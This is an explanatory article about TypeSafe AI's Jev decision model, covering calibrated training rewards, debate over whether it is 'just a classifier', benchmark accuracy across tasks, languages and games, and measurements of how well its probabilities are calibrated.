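The readout seems to matter more for how the model handles option names. When Sun and colleagues swapped the definitions of "yes" and "no", Laya's decisions wrongly followed the names in 76.9% of cases. Open-Jev, an encoder that averages its vectors over each option's full name and definition, did so in 19.5%. The averaging may explain part of that gap, but the two models also start from different encoders, so the size of its effect is unknown.

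All these designs lose the ability to write down intermediate results. An LLM can work out 17 × 24 by writing down 340 and 68 and then adding them, but a model that answers in one forward pass can't. Cheng and colleagues' model got 56% of multi-step arithmetic questions right, compared with 98% to 100% for the large hosted LLMs. Allahyar and colleagues tried to compensate in GLiDE by running 24 of its middle layers twice. This improved its scores modestly, by 0.69 and 0.56 points on two sets of held-out questions, and raised the median response time from 93 to 122 milliseconds. Running the layers three times made the results worse.

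### How training can reward honest probabilities

In the invented example, the 94% for billing is the probability that the next token is B, which may differ from the probability that billing is the right team. Asking an LLM to write `"confidence": 0.9` doesn't solve this problem, because the model generates those digits in the same way as any other text. To make the probabilities match how often the answers are right, training has to penalise probabilities that don't.

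A common penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and what happened. Consider a yes/no question for which the true chance of yes is p, while the model's answer is q. If the answer turns out to be yes, which counts as 1, the penalty is (1 − q)². If it turns out to be no, which counts as 0, the penalty is q². Over many such questions, the average is:

expected loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

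Multiplying this out gives p − 2pq + q², which is the same as:

expected loss = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) doesn't contain q, so the model's answer can't affect it. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive everywhere else. The model therefore gets the lowest average penalty by giving the true probability.

If the true chance is 70%, for example, the average penalty is 0.21 for an answer of 0.7, 0.25 for an answer of 0.5, and 0.30 for an answer of 1. The squaring is essential because with the plain difference, the average penalty would be 0.42 for an answer of 0.7 and only 0.30 for an answer of 1, so training would teach the model to exaggerate.

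Statisticians call a penalty that has its minimum only at the true probability a strictly proper scoring rule. Cross-entropy, the usual penalty in training both classifiers and LLMs, is another one. It equals the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The penalty for a confident mistake can therefore be very large, reaching 6.9 if the correct answer had a probability of one in a thousand and 13.8 if it had one in a million. For a yes/no question, the Brier penalty in the formula above can't exceed 1. JevLite and Cheng and colleagues' model both use a mixture of the two penalties.

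Calibrated training is much older than Jev, and LLMs first go through it when they learn to predict text by minimising cross-entropy. Deußer and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLMs were reasonably well calibrated after this first training, but their calibration tended to get worse after training on instructions and human preferences. This gives some support to Almeida's complaint about human feedback.

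A proper scoring rule also works when nobody knows the true probability. Cheng and colleagues trained their model partly in a simulation where a move may go wrong. Suppose the intended move happens 80% of the time, and otherwise the simulation picks one of three other moves at random. If the intended move and one of the other three are safe, the chance of avoiding a collision is 0.8 + 0.2 × 1/3, or about 87%. During training the model gets only one outcome per situation, either a collision or none, and never the 87% figure. But the average penalty is lowest when the model answers 87%, so training on many outcomes moves its answers toward that figure.

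For these cases, Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning. In each situation, the model draws 32 answers according to its own probabilities. Each draw that matches the real outcome adds to the reward, and each pair of draws that match each other reduces it. If the model puts all its probability on one answer, every draw agrees and the deduction is at its largest, so doing this is worthwhile only if that answer is nearly always right. On average, this reward is equivalent to the Brier score, so it is also highest when the model gives the true probability.

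### What RLCD might be

RLCD could work like this, which would fit its name. But TypeSafe hasn't published the reward, so it isn't known whether RLCD uses the Brier score or any other proper scoring rule.

The closest published method with a similar name is RLCR, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, which researchers at MIT presented in 2025. It trains an LLM to reason in writing, give an answer and then write down how confident it is. In ordinary RLVR, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. RLCR subtracts the Brier penalty for the stated confidence:

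reward = c − (q − c)²

Here, c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and q is the model's stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the model gets the highest average reward by honestly stating q = p. That average is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the reward also encourages the model to choose the answer most likely to be correct.

This wouldn't work with every proper scoring rule. If RLCR used the logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0.

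TypeSafe can't be doing exactly what RLCR does, because RLCR's models write text and give a confidence only for the answer they chose, whereas Jev gives a probability for every option. RLCD may still share RLCR's central idea, but their similar names aren't evidence of that.

In *What Is RLCD?*, Zhang (2026), a doctoral student at Fudan University, offers another guess: Jev is in effect a reward model that scores a programmer's options instead of chat replies, with calibration added to its training. Training on human feedback usually involves a reward model, which gives scores a and b to two possible replies. The probability that a person would prefer the first is then eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. With more than two replies, the probability that a given reply comes first is the softmax from the support ticket example. Zhang's idea is plausible, especially since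 Almeida worked on human feedback at OpenAI, but TypeSafe has not confirmed it.

Other developers without access to the original method trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD, with their own version of reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. In tests that Tang and Zheng review, the training improved the model's score by about eight points on a measure that weights all labels equally. Larger models without this training scored even higher. These tests provide some evidence about the imitation and the benefit of model size, but very little about TypeSafe's own method.

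No reward can guarantee calibration everywhere, whatever RLCD turns out to be. Molas points out in *Jev can't be calibrated* (2026) that calibration depends on the data as well as the model. Suppose that billing handles 90% of the tickets about bounced payouts at one company and 60% at another. If both companies send Jev the same text and the same descriptions, they get the same probability, which can't be right for both. In the derivation above, p is the frequency in the training data, and the frequency in a customer's data may differ. A company can reduce the problem by describing its own rules in the request, but it needs its own labelled examples to measure how large the problem is.

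### Is Jev "just a classifier"?

According to Molas, many people on Twitter dismissed Jev as "just a fine-tuned BERT" when it came out. BERT is an encoder that Google released in 2018, and programmers have built many classifiers by training it further on labelled examples. Raschka (2026) describes a similar first reaction in *Language Models for Text Classification*. Raschka had worked on classifiers for years and thought Jev would be easy to replicate, but later thought it worked better than expected.

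Molas replies to the critics that fine-tuning BERT requires labelled data and produces a model for only one task, whereas Jev needs just a description of the options, which a programmer can change with every request.

In a conventional classifier for four teams, the network has four outputs with fixed meanings, so the second might always mean billing. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines a decision model as one in which the caller chooses the number of options, so the same function has to score every option, whatever it is. GLiDE meets this definition even though its head has 255 fixed outputs, because each output stands for a code and the request determines what the code means. For example, the code B can mean billing in one request and "ask a person" in the next.

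This is a good answer to the remark about BERT, but it doesn't show that Jev is a new kind of model, because earlier classifiers also accepted their labels with each request. One older method uses a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. A program gives it the ticket and the sentence "This message is about billing", then does the same with a sentence for each of the other teams and compares the scores. Tang and Zheng list several such small encoders among Jev's predecessors. In their view, decision models mainly package existing parts: options that the caller sets, a guaranteed format, many questions in one request, and a probability meant for direct use by software.

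Molas's reply also assumes that the model follows the descriptions, but Jev failed to do so on nearly a third of questions in the test with swapped definitions. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) is named after this weakness. A programmer can change the options on every request, but the model may give more weight to a misleading name than to a careful description.

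Almeida, the founder of TypeSafe AI, said in a podcast with the investors Andreessen Horowitz that Jev is definitely a classifier, and that classifiers were designed to be useful. Almeida added that Jev may now be better than the single-task models a professional machine-learning team would have built in 2019. Tests could settle that claim about quality, unlike the argument over what to call Jev.

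Raschka calls Jev essentially a text classifier, but one that covers far more tasks than a specialised model, so critics are wrong to call it "just" a classifier. For a narrow, well-defined problem, Raschka expects a specialised classifier to be at least as accurate, fast and cheap. A company that has sorted its tickets into the same four queues for years, and kept the records, should probably train its own classifier. If it reorganises its teams every few months, those records go out of date, and being able to rewrite Jev's options is much more useful.

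## How accurate Jev is and where it fails

At the launch, Almeida wrote that Jev matches existing LLMs on "System One tasks". TypeSafe AI's documentation describes a suitable question as a "gut-check", a judgement that a very knowledgeable person could make in a few seconds with the relevant information. This doesn't make clear to developers which tasks qualify. For example, an experienced lawyer might be able to decide in a few seconds whether a contract clause is legal, but few other people could.

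The most detailed evidence comes from Deußer and colleagues, who tested version 1.13.0 on 37 public datasets at the University of Bonn.

### The Bonn benchmark

The datasets include film reviews, questions to a bank, exam questions, toxic messages and contract clauses, all with answers to check Jev's against. The team sent Jev 346,009 requests, which took a little over five hours. For each dataset they wrote one template that turned an example into a request, tried it on 20 examples from outside the test, and did not change it after that. The requests contained no solved examples.

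Freezing the templates prevents researchers from rewording a question until the score looks good, so a developer who tries several wordings may get better results than these. The team also switched the option names from numbers to letters so that a name couldn't serve as a hint. In an early version, the name "36" appeared in a question about which element has the atomic number 36.

Qwen3.8-27B and the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B, the two open-weight LLMs in the comparison, answered the same requests without any written reasoning.

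To estimate how much chance might have affected each score, the team randomly resampled each dataset 500 times, recalculated the score each time, and reported the range that contained the middle 95% of results. The range is 96.3% to 96.7% for 25,000 film reviews, but 66.4% to 82.8% for a set of 116 messages, so small differences between scores on the smaller set mean very little.

### Everyday judgements about short texts

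For most of the datasets, the score is accuracy, the percentage of answers that are right. These are some of the results:

| Task | Dataset | Options | Jev | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the language of a text | Language ID | 20 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Is a film review positive or negative? | IMDB | 2 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| Pick the sensible continuation | HellaSwag | 4 | 95.5% | 94.9% | 82.9% |
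| Decide which of two nouns fits a gap | WinoGrande | 2 | 91.4% | 76.3% | 61.6% |
| Answer yes or no from a passage | BoolQ | 2 | 91.3% | 87.6% | 82.2% |
| Sort requests to an assistant by intent | CLINC150 | 151 | 89.5% | 88.8% | 68.3% |
| Sort questions to a bank by intent | Banking77 | 77 | 79.7% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| Does one text follow from another? | ANLI | 3 | 73.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| Is financial news good, bad or neutral? | Financial PhraseBank | 3 | 73.0% | 67.7% | 65.2% |
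| Name the emotion in a short message | Emotion | 6 | 58.5% | 57.1% | 56.9% |

Jev does best when the answer depends on the gist of a short text. Judging the sentiment of film reviews is easy, since even Gemma, a smaller model, gets nearly all of them right. Jev's results on common sense and reading are more impressive because Gemma scores much lower on those tasks.

CLINC150 is the closest of these to sorting support tickets. One of its 151 options is for requests that fit none of the others. Jev chose that option for 77.6% of such requests, and it was right 94.1% of the times it chose it. This supports the advice to add an "other" option, though Jev still assigned the remaining 22.4% of those requests to unrelated intents.

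The low scores have different causes. People wrote ANLI's questions to fool earlier models, in three rounds of increasing difficulty. Jev's accuracy fell from 81.4% in the first round to 67.7% in the third. Some of Banking77's intents overlap, so some of Jev's "wrong" answers may be as defensible as the official ones. Emotion's labels come from hashtags, which are an unreliable guide to what a message expresses. Three models of very different ability all scored between 56% and 59% on Emotion, which suggests the labels are the main problem.

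### Looking for rare things

Accuracy is misleading when a program is looking for something rare. The AGB-DE dataset contains 755 clauses from German consumer contracts, and about 5% of them are void under German law. A program that called every clause valid would be about 95% accurate but would find none of the void clauses.

For such tasks, the Bonn team used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the percentage of flagged clauses that really are void, and recall is the percentage of void clauses that the program flags:

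F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect program and 0 for one that finds nothing. Jev scored 0.204. Flagging every clause would score 0.09, with a precision of 0.049 and a recall of 1, so Jev did better than that but is nowhere near accurate enough to replace a lawyer. Qwen flagged no void clauses and scored 0.

A low F1 can mean that the model can't tell the two groups apart or that the program uses the wrong threshold. AUROC helps distinguish these explanations. It is the chance that a randomly chosen void clause gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen valid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Jev's AUROC on the contract clauses was 0.784, and the team found that no other threshold would have helped, so the low F1 is because Jev isn't good at this task.

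The results were very different for prompt injections, which are texts with hidden instructions meant to take control of an AI system. Jev's AUROC was 0.982, so it nearly always gave an attack a higher probability than a harmless message. But with the threshold at 0.5, the obvious choice, it missed 30 of the 60 attacks and flagged none of the 56 harmless messages, according to counts calculated from the published figures. A company that used this threshold would have no false alarms and might conclude that Jev was working well.

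Jev tends to say yes too often when a request contains many yes/no questions about rare things. The GoEmotions test covers 28 emotions, of which usually only one or two apply to a comment. Jev answers each question in isolation, so it can't take this into account and says yes to far too many. Its F1, averaged over the emotions, was 0.243. On a similar test for eight kinds of unfair clause in terms of service, its F1 was 0.499, but choosing better thresholds raised that to 0.748.

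Companies also want models that check whether a document supports a claim, for example to catch something an LLM has made up. The benchmark for these grounding checks uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing gives 50% however rare the unsupported claims are. Jev averaged 78.6% over eleven sources, ranging from 90.6% on the easiest to 59.8% on the hardest.

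### How far Jev is ahead

Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets, Qwen scored higher on nine, and the two tied on one. Only 11 of Jev's leads were large enough that the two models' 95% ranges didn't overlap. None of Qwen's leads were that large, so the other 26 datasets show no clear difference.

Some of Jev's clear leads are large, such as 15.1 percentage points on WinoGrande, 10.1 on MMLU's exam questions and 8.9 on a reading test in 122 language varieties. Most of Qwen's leads are tiny, and its 2.6-point lead on prompt injection amounts to three messages. Gemma scored lower than Jev on every dataset, but it is a much smaller model.

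The comparison favors Jev in two ways. Deußer and colleagues wrote the requests for Jev and didn't adapt them to the other models, and they switched off Qwen's ability to reason before answering. They expect that reasoning would raise the open models' accuracy, at a higher cost. They also didn't test any of the large commercial LLMs, which many developers would otherwise use. So the results support Almeida's claim of similar intelligence if "existing LLMs" means a good open model that answers without reasoning first, but they don't show how Jev compares with the best LLMs available.

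### What TypeSafe warns about

TypeSafe's documentation has a page called "Model jaggedness", a term for the way AI models can be very good at one task and bad at another that seems no harder. According to Botmonster Tech, the documentation says that Jev can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic. Deußer and colleagues say it is also imprecise with numbers and struggles with long inputs and problems that take several steps. TypeSafe says that English is Jev's primary language.

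The company deserves credit for publishing such a list, and most of it fits the results. Two of Jev's worst scores came from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Jev scored 32.2% on finding where a text switches from a human author to a machine, and 35.0% on solving short mystery stories. Both tasks require close reading of a long text or several steps of reasoning. Jev got everything right on some other BIG-bench tasks, such as telling cause from effect.

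Jev's overall BIG-bench score of 81.4% doesn't measure how well it handles numbers. The team followed TypeSafe's advice to leave arithmetic to ordinary code, so they removed the tasks that involve mathematics, programming or many dates and numbers before they started. Their evidence about calculation comes from exam questions instead.

### The MMLU puzzle

MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in English, covering subjects from school mathematics to law. C-Eval is a similar set in Chinese. The Bonn team divided each into subjects that mostly require calculation, such as mathematics, physics and accounting, and all the others:

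| Questions | Jev | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, calculation | 94.3% | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| MMLU, other subjects | 91.3% | 83.0% | 69.8% |
| C-Eval, calculation | 81.4% | 74.4% | 46.2% |
| C-Eval, other subjects | 84.9% | 81.2% | 56.6% |

Jev did better on MMLU's calculation questions than on the rest, scoring 96.0% in college mathematics and 99.0% in college physics. These results are hard to reconcile with TypeSafe's warning that Jev can't do arithmetic. A model that can't write down intermediate results should do worse on calculation questions, as Jev did on the Chinese exam and both open models did on both exams.

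The difference in language doesn't explain the reversal, because being worse at Chinese should lower Jev's scores on both kinds of C-Eval question without changing their order. MMLU's calculation questions aren't unusually easy either, or the open models would have done well on them too. The team therefore suspected that Jev's training data had contained the MMLU questions, which have been on the internet for years and could have been included by accident.

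The team ran two further tests on the 2,207 calculation questions. In the first, they moved every option to a different letter, so a model that had memorised only the letter of each correct answer would get the questions wrong. Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%.

In the second test, they removed the question and left only the subject and the four options. If Jev had memorised the correct option in each set, it could still have picked it. But its accuracy fell to 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing and below the 37.3% it got in the same test on C-Eval.

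These tests rule out two simple kinds of memorisation, but not a third. If Jev had learned to connect the full text of a question with the answer "24", it could choose "24" under any letter, but it couldn't identify that answer without the question. A model that actually solved the problems in one pass would produce the same results.

Changing the numbers in the questions would show whether the answers were memorised, because a memorised answer would then be wrong. Deußer and colleagues left this test to future work. They think the most plausible explanation is that the training data included the questions, but note that nobody can confirm this without access to that data.

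Jev scored 94.8% in high-school mathematics on MMLU and 59.6% on C-Eval, a gap that the averages don't show.

The two exams may differ in difficulty, but Qwen's and Gemma's results show no sign of a difference large enough to explain a 35-point gap.

The puzzle also casts some doubt on Jev's scores on other well-known English datasets. Jev's two largest accuracy leads over Qwen are on WinoGrande and MMLU, which have both been public for years. Qwen's developers may also have trained on public test questions. Testing on a company's own unpublished tickets avoids this problem for both models.

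### Other languages

Belebele has the same 900 reading questions in each of 122 language varieties, so it shows the effect of language clearly. Jev answered 97.2% correctly in English. Its median score across the varieties was 91.1%, and it scored at least 90% in 71 of them. But it scored below 70% in ten, including Nigerian Fulfulde, where it got 37.4%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

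Jev's accuracy also fell in some languages on other tests. When the Bonn team asked it to sort sentences into seven topics, it got 91% to 92% right in the best languages but 19.6% in Santali written in the Ol Chiki script, close to the 14% expected from guessing. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it got 90.5% in English and 82.7% in French, but between 33.8% and 70.3% in 16 African languages. Languages that did badly on one test tended to do badly on another, so the cause is probably the language rather than the task. Unfamiliar scripts can't be the whole explanation, because many of the weakest languages use the Latin alphabet.

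Jev still scored higher than the open models, averaging 86.7% on Belebele against 77.8% for Qwen and 68.4% for Gemma. A company with customers in Spain probably has little to worry about, but a test in English isn't enough for one that serves northern Nigeria. TypeSafe promised that version 1.14.0 would improve most in languages other than English, but the Bonn results are all for the previous version.

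### Scores on a scale

For score questions, Deußer and colleagues measured how closely Jev's ranking of the texts matched the human raters' ranking. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

Jev did well when the scale described the text itself. The correlation was 0.890 for how similar two sentences are, 0.851 for how positive a film review is and 0.841 for how offensive a statement is. Accuracy can be too strict a measure for scales. On the film reviews, Jev chose the exact level out of five only 57.9% of the time, but its scores were off by just half a level on average, which is good enough for sorting a list.

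Jev did much worse at judging the quality of AI-written text. For summaries of news articles, the correlation averaged 0.554. Jev's fluency ratings for these summaries differed from the experts' by an average of 1.77 levels on a five-level scale, and were usually too low. For chatbot replies, the correlation was 0.399 for helpfulness and 0.369 for correctness. Rating correctness takes more than a quick impression, because the judge has to check what the reply says. Judging AI-written text was also the only area where Qwen matched or slightly beat Jev, with a higher correlation on 9 of 12 scales. Developers who want a cheap replacement for an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output, should therefore be careful about what they ask Jev to grade.

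### One decision after another

An AI agent makes a series of decisions, and each affects the next. To test Jev in that role, the Bonn team connected it to five games. At every step, a program described the situation and listed the legal moves as options, then carried out the move Jev gave the highest probability.

ALFWorld consists of household chores described in text, such as putting a clean mug in the coffee machine. TextWorld generates small adventure games, and in BabyAI-Text the player has to find and move objects on a grid. In FrozenLake, the player crosses slippery ice with holes in it, and any move may slip to either side. The fifth game is blackjack. The table gives the percentage of games that each model completed or, for blackjack, the percentage of hands it won:

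| Game | Number of games | Jev | Qwen | Gemma | Reference player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 134 | 35.1% | 54.5% | 6.7% | 90.3% |
| TextWorld | 90 | 42.2% | 51.1% | 12.2% | 100% |
| BabyAI-Text | 250 | 20.8% | 16.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Blackjack | 5,000 | 42.6% | 41.2% | 41.1% | 44.0% |
| FrozenLake | 500 | 13.4% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 74.8% |

The reference players in TextWorld and BabyAI-Text have information that the models lack, such as where an object is hidden, so 100% isn't a fair target. In FrozenLake and blackjack, the reference is the best possible strategy.

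Jev did well at blackjack, choosing the best move 90.0% of the time, against 84.9% for Qwen. The team could calculate the best move in every situation, and scoring moves is more informative than counting wins because luck decides most hands. The request contains all the relevant information (the player's cards and the dealer's visible card), and the right strategy is common knowledge.

In ALFWorld, Jev mostly failed by repeating itself. Nearly 45% of its steps duplicated one of the previous two, with the same result. In 21 of the games it made the same useless move at least ten times in a row, and once it did so 46 times. The program included the full history in every request, so Jev's input showed that these moves hadn't worked.

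BabyAI-Text shows the same fault even more clearly. Jev made the same move as the reference player 52% of the time on the first step of a mission, but 7% of the time from the seventh step on, less often than random choice would. It kept walking forward, and after the first step 96% of those moves ran into a wall or an object. The team then added instructions from another benchmark, including a tip that repeating an action makes no sense if nothing changes. Jev turned more often, but 94% of its forward moves still hit an obstacle. It completed 25.6% of the missions instead of 20.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

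In FrozenLake, the safest route often runs along a wall, or away from the goal for a while, so that no slip ends in a hole. Jev moved right or down, toward the goal, in all but 2 of its 4,354 decisions, although the best move was left or up about half the time.

To find out why, the team asked for the best move at 500 fixed positions and varied the request. With the original wording, Jev was right 32.0% of the time. Explaining the safe strategy raised this only to 37.0%, but listing the squares where each move could end, with their probabilities, raised it to 62.4%. So Jev can often choose well between consequences it is given, but it rarely works them out from the rules. When the team made the ice safe to walk on, Jev chose correctly 83.8% of the time, but it failed at all 34 positions where the shortest safe path began with a detour.

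Qwen shares most of these failures, though it explored better in ALFWorld and repeated itself less. Jev followed instructions more closely. It completed all ten of the easiest cooking games in TextWorld, while Qwen lost eight of them by cooking an ingredient that the recipe didn't call for cooking. Deußer and colleagues hypothesize that Jev may ignore its history because it was trained on single decisions. Whatever the cause, they recommend that the surrounding code keep track of what the agent has already tried and that each option state what it would lead to. Jev's probabilities can't replace these measures, because outside blackjack they were a poor guide to which moves were right.

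### Numbers instead of words

All of these tests use text that people could understand. Konak (2026), in *More Features Are Not More Evidence*, gave Jev accelerometer readings instead. The accelerometer in a smartwatch or phone records movement along three axes, and software can use the readings to recognise what the wearer is doing. Developers normally train a classifier to do this on many labelled recordings. Konak tested whether Jev could do it without labelled recordings.

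The test used 1,800 five-second recordings from three public datasets, which cover 18, 6 and 12 activities, with 50 recordings of each activity. Konak described every recording to Jev 1.13.0 in three ways, for a total of 5,400 decisions. The first description contained 20 statistics, such as the average and the highest reading on each axis. The second added 12 more, including the main frequency of the movement. The third contained all 32 numbers and English text describing many of them as low, moderate or high.

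Jev did badly on all three datasets. Konak measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each activity. Jev's best results were 0.038, 0.118 and 0.089, while classifiers trained on recordings of other people scored between 0.686 and 0.907. Claude Sonnet 5, an LLM from Anthropic, also did poorly, though it scored higher than Jev in every comparison.

The extra statistics made Jev worse. With 32 numbers, it answered "walking" for 899 of the 900 recordings in one dataset, all 300 in another and 595 of the 600 in the third. A conventional classifier trained on the same 32 numbers scored between 0.71 and 0.89, so the numbers did contain information about the activity. Adding the English text recovered some of the loss. Konak can't tell whether the words themselves helped or whether the gain came from the longer input, the repeated information or the changed format.

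This task hardly fits TypeSafe's own definition of a gut-check, since few people could recognise walking from 32 statistics. The study is still a useful warning, because nothing in the replies looked broken. Jev returned a valid activity every time, in about 0.3 seconds.

In 86 of the replies, the probabilities failed Konak's check that they cover every activity and add up to 1. In another 96, Jev returned a different activity from the one that Konak's code picked as the most probable. Rounding and ties may explain both of these small irregularities, but code that expects a total of exactly 1 will occasionally fail.

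Jev shows a similar weakness on medical data, where the newer version has also been tested. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) compares two versions of Jev with open models on several kinds of medical decision. Version 1.14 got 62.3% right overall and the other version 61.6%, so the update made little difference. Jev scored above 94% on two of the datasets, but version 1.14 averaged only 39.4% on physiological assessment, where the input is mostly numbers. On CTG-21, one such dataset, the two versions scored between 20.7% and 27.6%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 53.5%.

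The medical results are also less favorable to Jev than the comparison with Qwen. Gemma4-31B-IT got 66.3% overall, four points more than Jev 1.14, and the open decision model D3-27B got 66.5%. Gemma4-31B-IT is a larger relative of the model that lost to Jev on all 37 datasets in Bonn.

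## Whether the probabilities mean what they say

A model that makes mistakes can still be useful in automation if its probabilities show how many mistakes to expect. TypeSafe says Jev's probabilities are calibrated, but it has published no measurements of this. Islam points out that the launch post uses the predictions of the largest and most expensive outside models as its reference. Those models can be wrong or badly calibrated, so agreement with them is weak evidence that Jev is calibrated. Several independent researchers have since compared Jev's probabilities with known answers.

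### How to measure calibration

For a yes/no question, let p̂ be the model's probability of yes, and let Y be 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The model is calibrated if, for every value p:

P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p

The vertical bar means "given that". For example, among the questions to which the model gives 0.7, the true answer must be yes 70% of the time. For choice questions, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a version that covers only the top option. Among the questions where the top option has probability c, that option must be right for a share c of them.

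Both definitions apply to groups of answers. A single ticket either belongs with billing or doesn't, so it can't show whether 97% was the right probability. Calibration also doesn't make a model useful for sorting. If 40% of all tickets belong with billing, a model that gives billing a 40% probability on every ticket is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help separate billing tickets from the rest. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that calibrated probabilities give a reliable estimate of the average loss over many decisions but don't make a model good at individual ones.

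The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by probability, and in each bin compares the average probability with the share of answers that were right. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| Probability of the top option | Answers | Average probability | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 46 (92%) | 0.03 |
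| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 (70%) | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 8 (40%) | 0.15 |

The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.06

The probabilities are off by six percentage points on average. For nouls, the calculation compares the average probability of yes with the share of questions whose true answer is yes.

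ECE can hide errors that cancel out within a bin. Suppose the 30 answers in the middle bin are split evenly between billing and sales, and all 15 billing answers are right but only 6 of the sales answers are. The bin still has 21 right answers and a gap of 0.05, although 75% is far too low for billing and far too high for sales. With small samples, ECE can also show errors that don't exist. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers a probability of 0.7, luck alone will typically move the share of right answers by about ten percentage points, and ECE counts that as an error. The result also depends on the number of bins, so small differences between studies mean little.

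### Three kinds of question, three kinds of error

Deußer and colleagues measured calibration in their Bonn benchmark with 15 bins. These are the ECEs when all the answers of each kind are pooled:

| Questions | Jev | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| One noul at a time | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Many nouls in one request | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

An ECE of 0.028 over nearly 280,000 choice answers is very good, but three large datasets supply 63% of those answers. Weighting all 22 choice datasets equally gives an average of 0.061, which is a better guide for a company with a single task. The ECE on individual datasets ranged from 0.003 for identifying languages to 0.279 for naming emotions, and was at most 0.05 on 14 of the 22.

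Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, meaning that its average top probability was higher than its accuracy. It was worst calibrated on the datasets where it made the most mistakes, and those are the tasks where a company most needs to know how far to trust an answer. Some of the calibration error comes from the datasets, since no model can be well calibrated against labels as unreliable as the emotion hashtags.

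For single nouls, by contrast, Jev's probabilities were slightly too low. Over eight datasets, its average probability of yes was 0.465, while the true share of yes answers was 0.518. This helps explain why it missed half of the prompt injections at a threshold of 0.5, even though it ranked nearly all of them above the harmless messages.

The largest error came from requests that ask many yes/no questions at once. Jev's average probability of yes was 0.209, but the true share of yes answers was only 0.041. The difference, 0.168, equals the expected calibration error (ECE), which can happen only if the probabilities are too high in practically every bin. At these average rates, Jev's probabilities for a request with 28 questions would add up to nearly six yeses, when the true number is about one.

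Deußer and colleagues attribute this to Jev answering each noul without regard to the other 27 emotions on the list. In a choice question, raising the probability of grief would mean lowering that of another emotion. A model that answers each noul separately could still avoid the error by giving rare emotions suitably low probabilities. But it would need information about how rare each emotion is, and the question doesn't include that unless the programmer adds it.

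It is hard to credit RLCD, TypeSafe's training method, with much of Jev's calibration, because Qwen, an ordinary chat model, did about as well. Over the 33 datasets with a choice or noul question, Jev's average ECE was 0.074 and Qwen's was 0.075. Jev has a clear lead when the choice questions are pooled, but this comes mainly from the large multilingual datasets, where it is also more accurate. An LLM's probabilities can still be very unreliable. Gemma's top probability on choices averaged 93.6%, but its accuracy was 72.8%.

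### Too confident about search results and bank customers

Search engines often use a fast keyword search to find perhaps a hundred candidate passages, then a slower model, the reranker, to put the most relevant ones first. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev as a reranker and compared its probabilities with the judgements of human assessors for TREC, a series of search evaluations that the US standards agency NIST organises. The assessors had graded each passage on four levels from "irrelevant" to "perfectly relevant". Jev got a score question with the same four levels and the official definition of each. Its probability that a passage is relevant is the sum of the probabilities of the top two levels.

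Jev's ECE was 0.211 on 2,786 query-passage pairs from the 2021 evaluation, known as DL21. Only 66% of the pairs to which it gave a probability above 0.9 were relevant. The figure was 64% for FLAN-UL2, an older open LLM, and 42% for MiniLM, a small dedicated reranker.

Jev was the only model that gave probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. It did so for 1,006 pairs and was wrong about 158 of them, or 16%. Jev rounds to two decimals, so a 1 may stand for 0.996, but rounding can explain an error rate of about 1% at most. The logarithmic penalty for a wrong answer given with certainty would be infinite, so Zhuang and colleagues moved these probabilities one millionth away from 0 or 1, which makes the penalty for each mistake 13.8. The 158 mistakes account for 158 × 13.8 / 2,786 = 0.78 of Jev's average penalty of 1.315, which is about as much as FLAN-UL2's entire average.

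Some of this apparent overconfidence is disagreement about what "relevant" means. In TREC's scheme, a passage on the right subject that doesn't answer the query isn't relevant, so a model with a looser standard will look overconfident. When Zhuang and colleagues replaced the official definitions with a simpler two-level question, Jev's Brier score rose from 0.213 to 0.322 (lower is better), although its ranking of the passages hardly changed. In *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer, 2026), Jev's ECE was likewise lower with a question that matched the assessors' definition (0.075) than with another question (0.224).

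Islam, a data engineer at the consultancy Verne, tested Jev on 1,232 customer messages from Banking77, a dataset with 77 possible intents. Jev's average confidence was 88.1% and its accuracy was 79.5%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.086. Deußer and colleagues got almost the same ECE, 0.087, on more messages from the same dataset, which supports this result.

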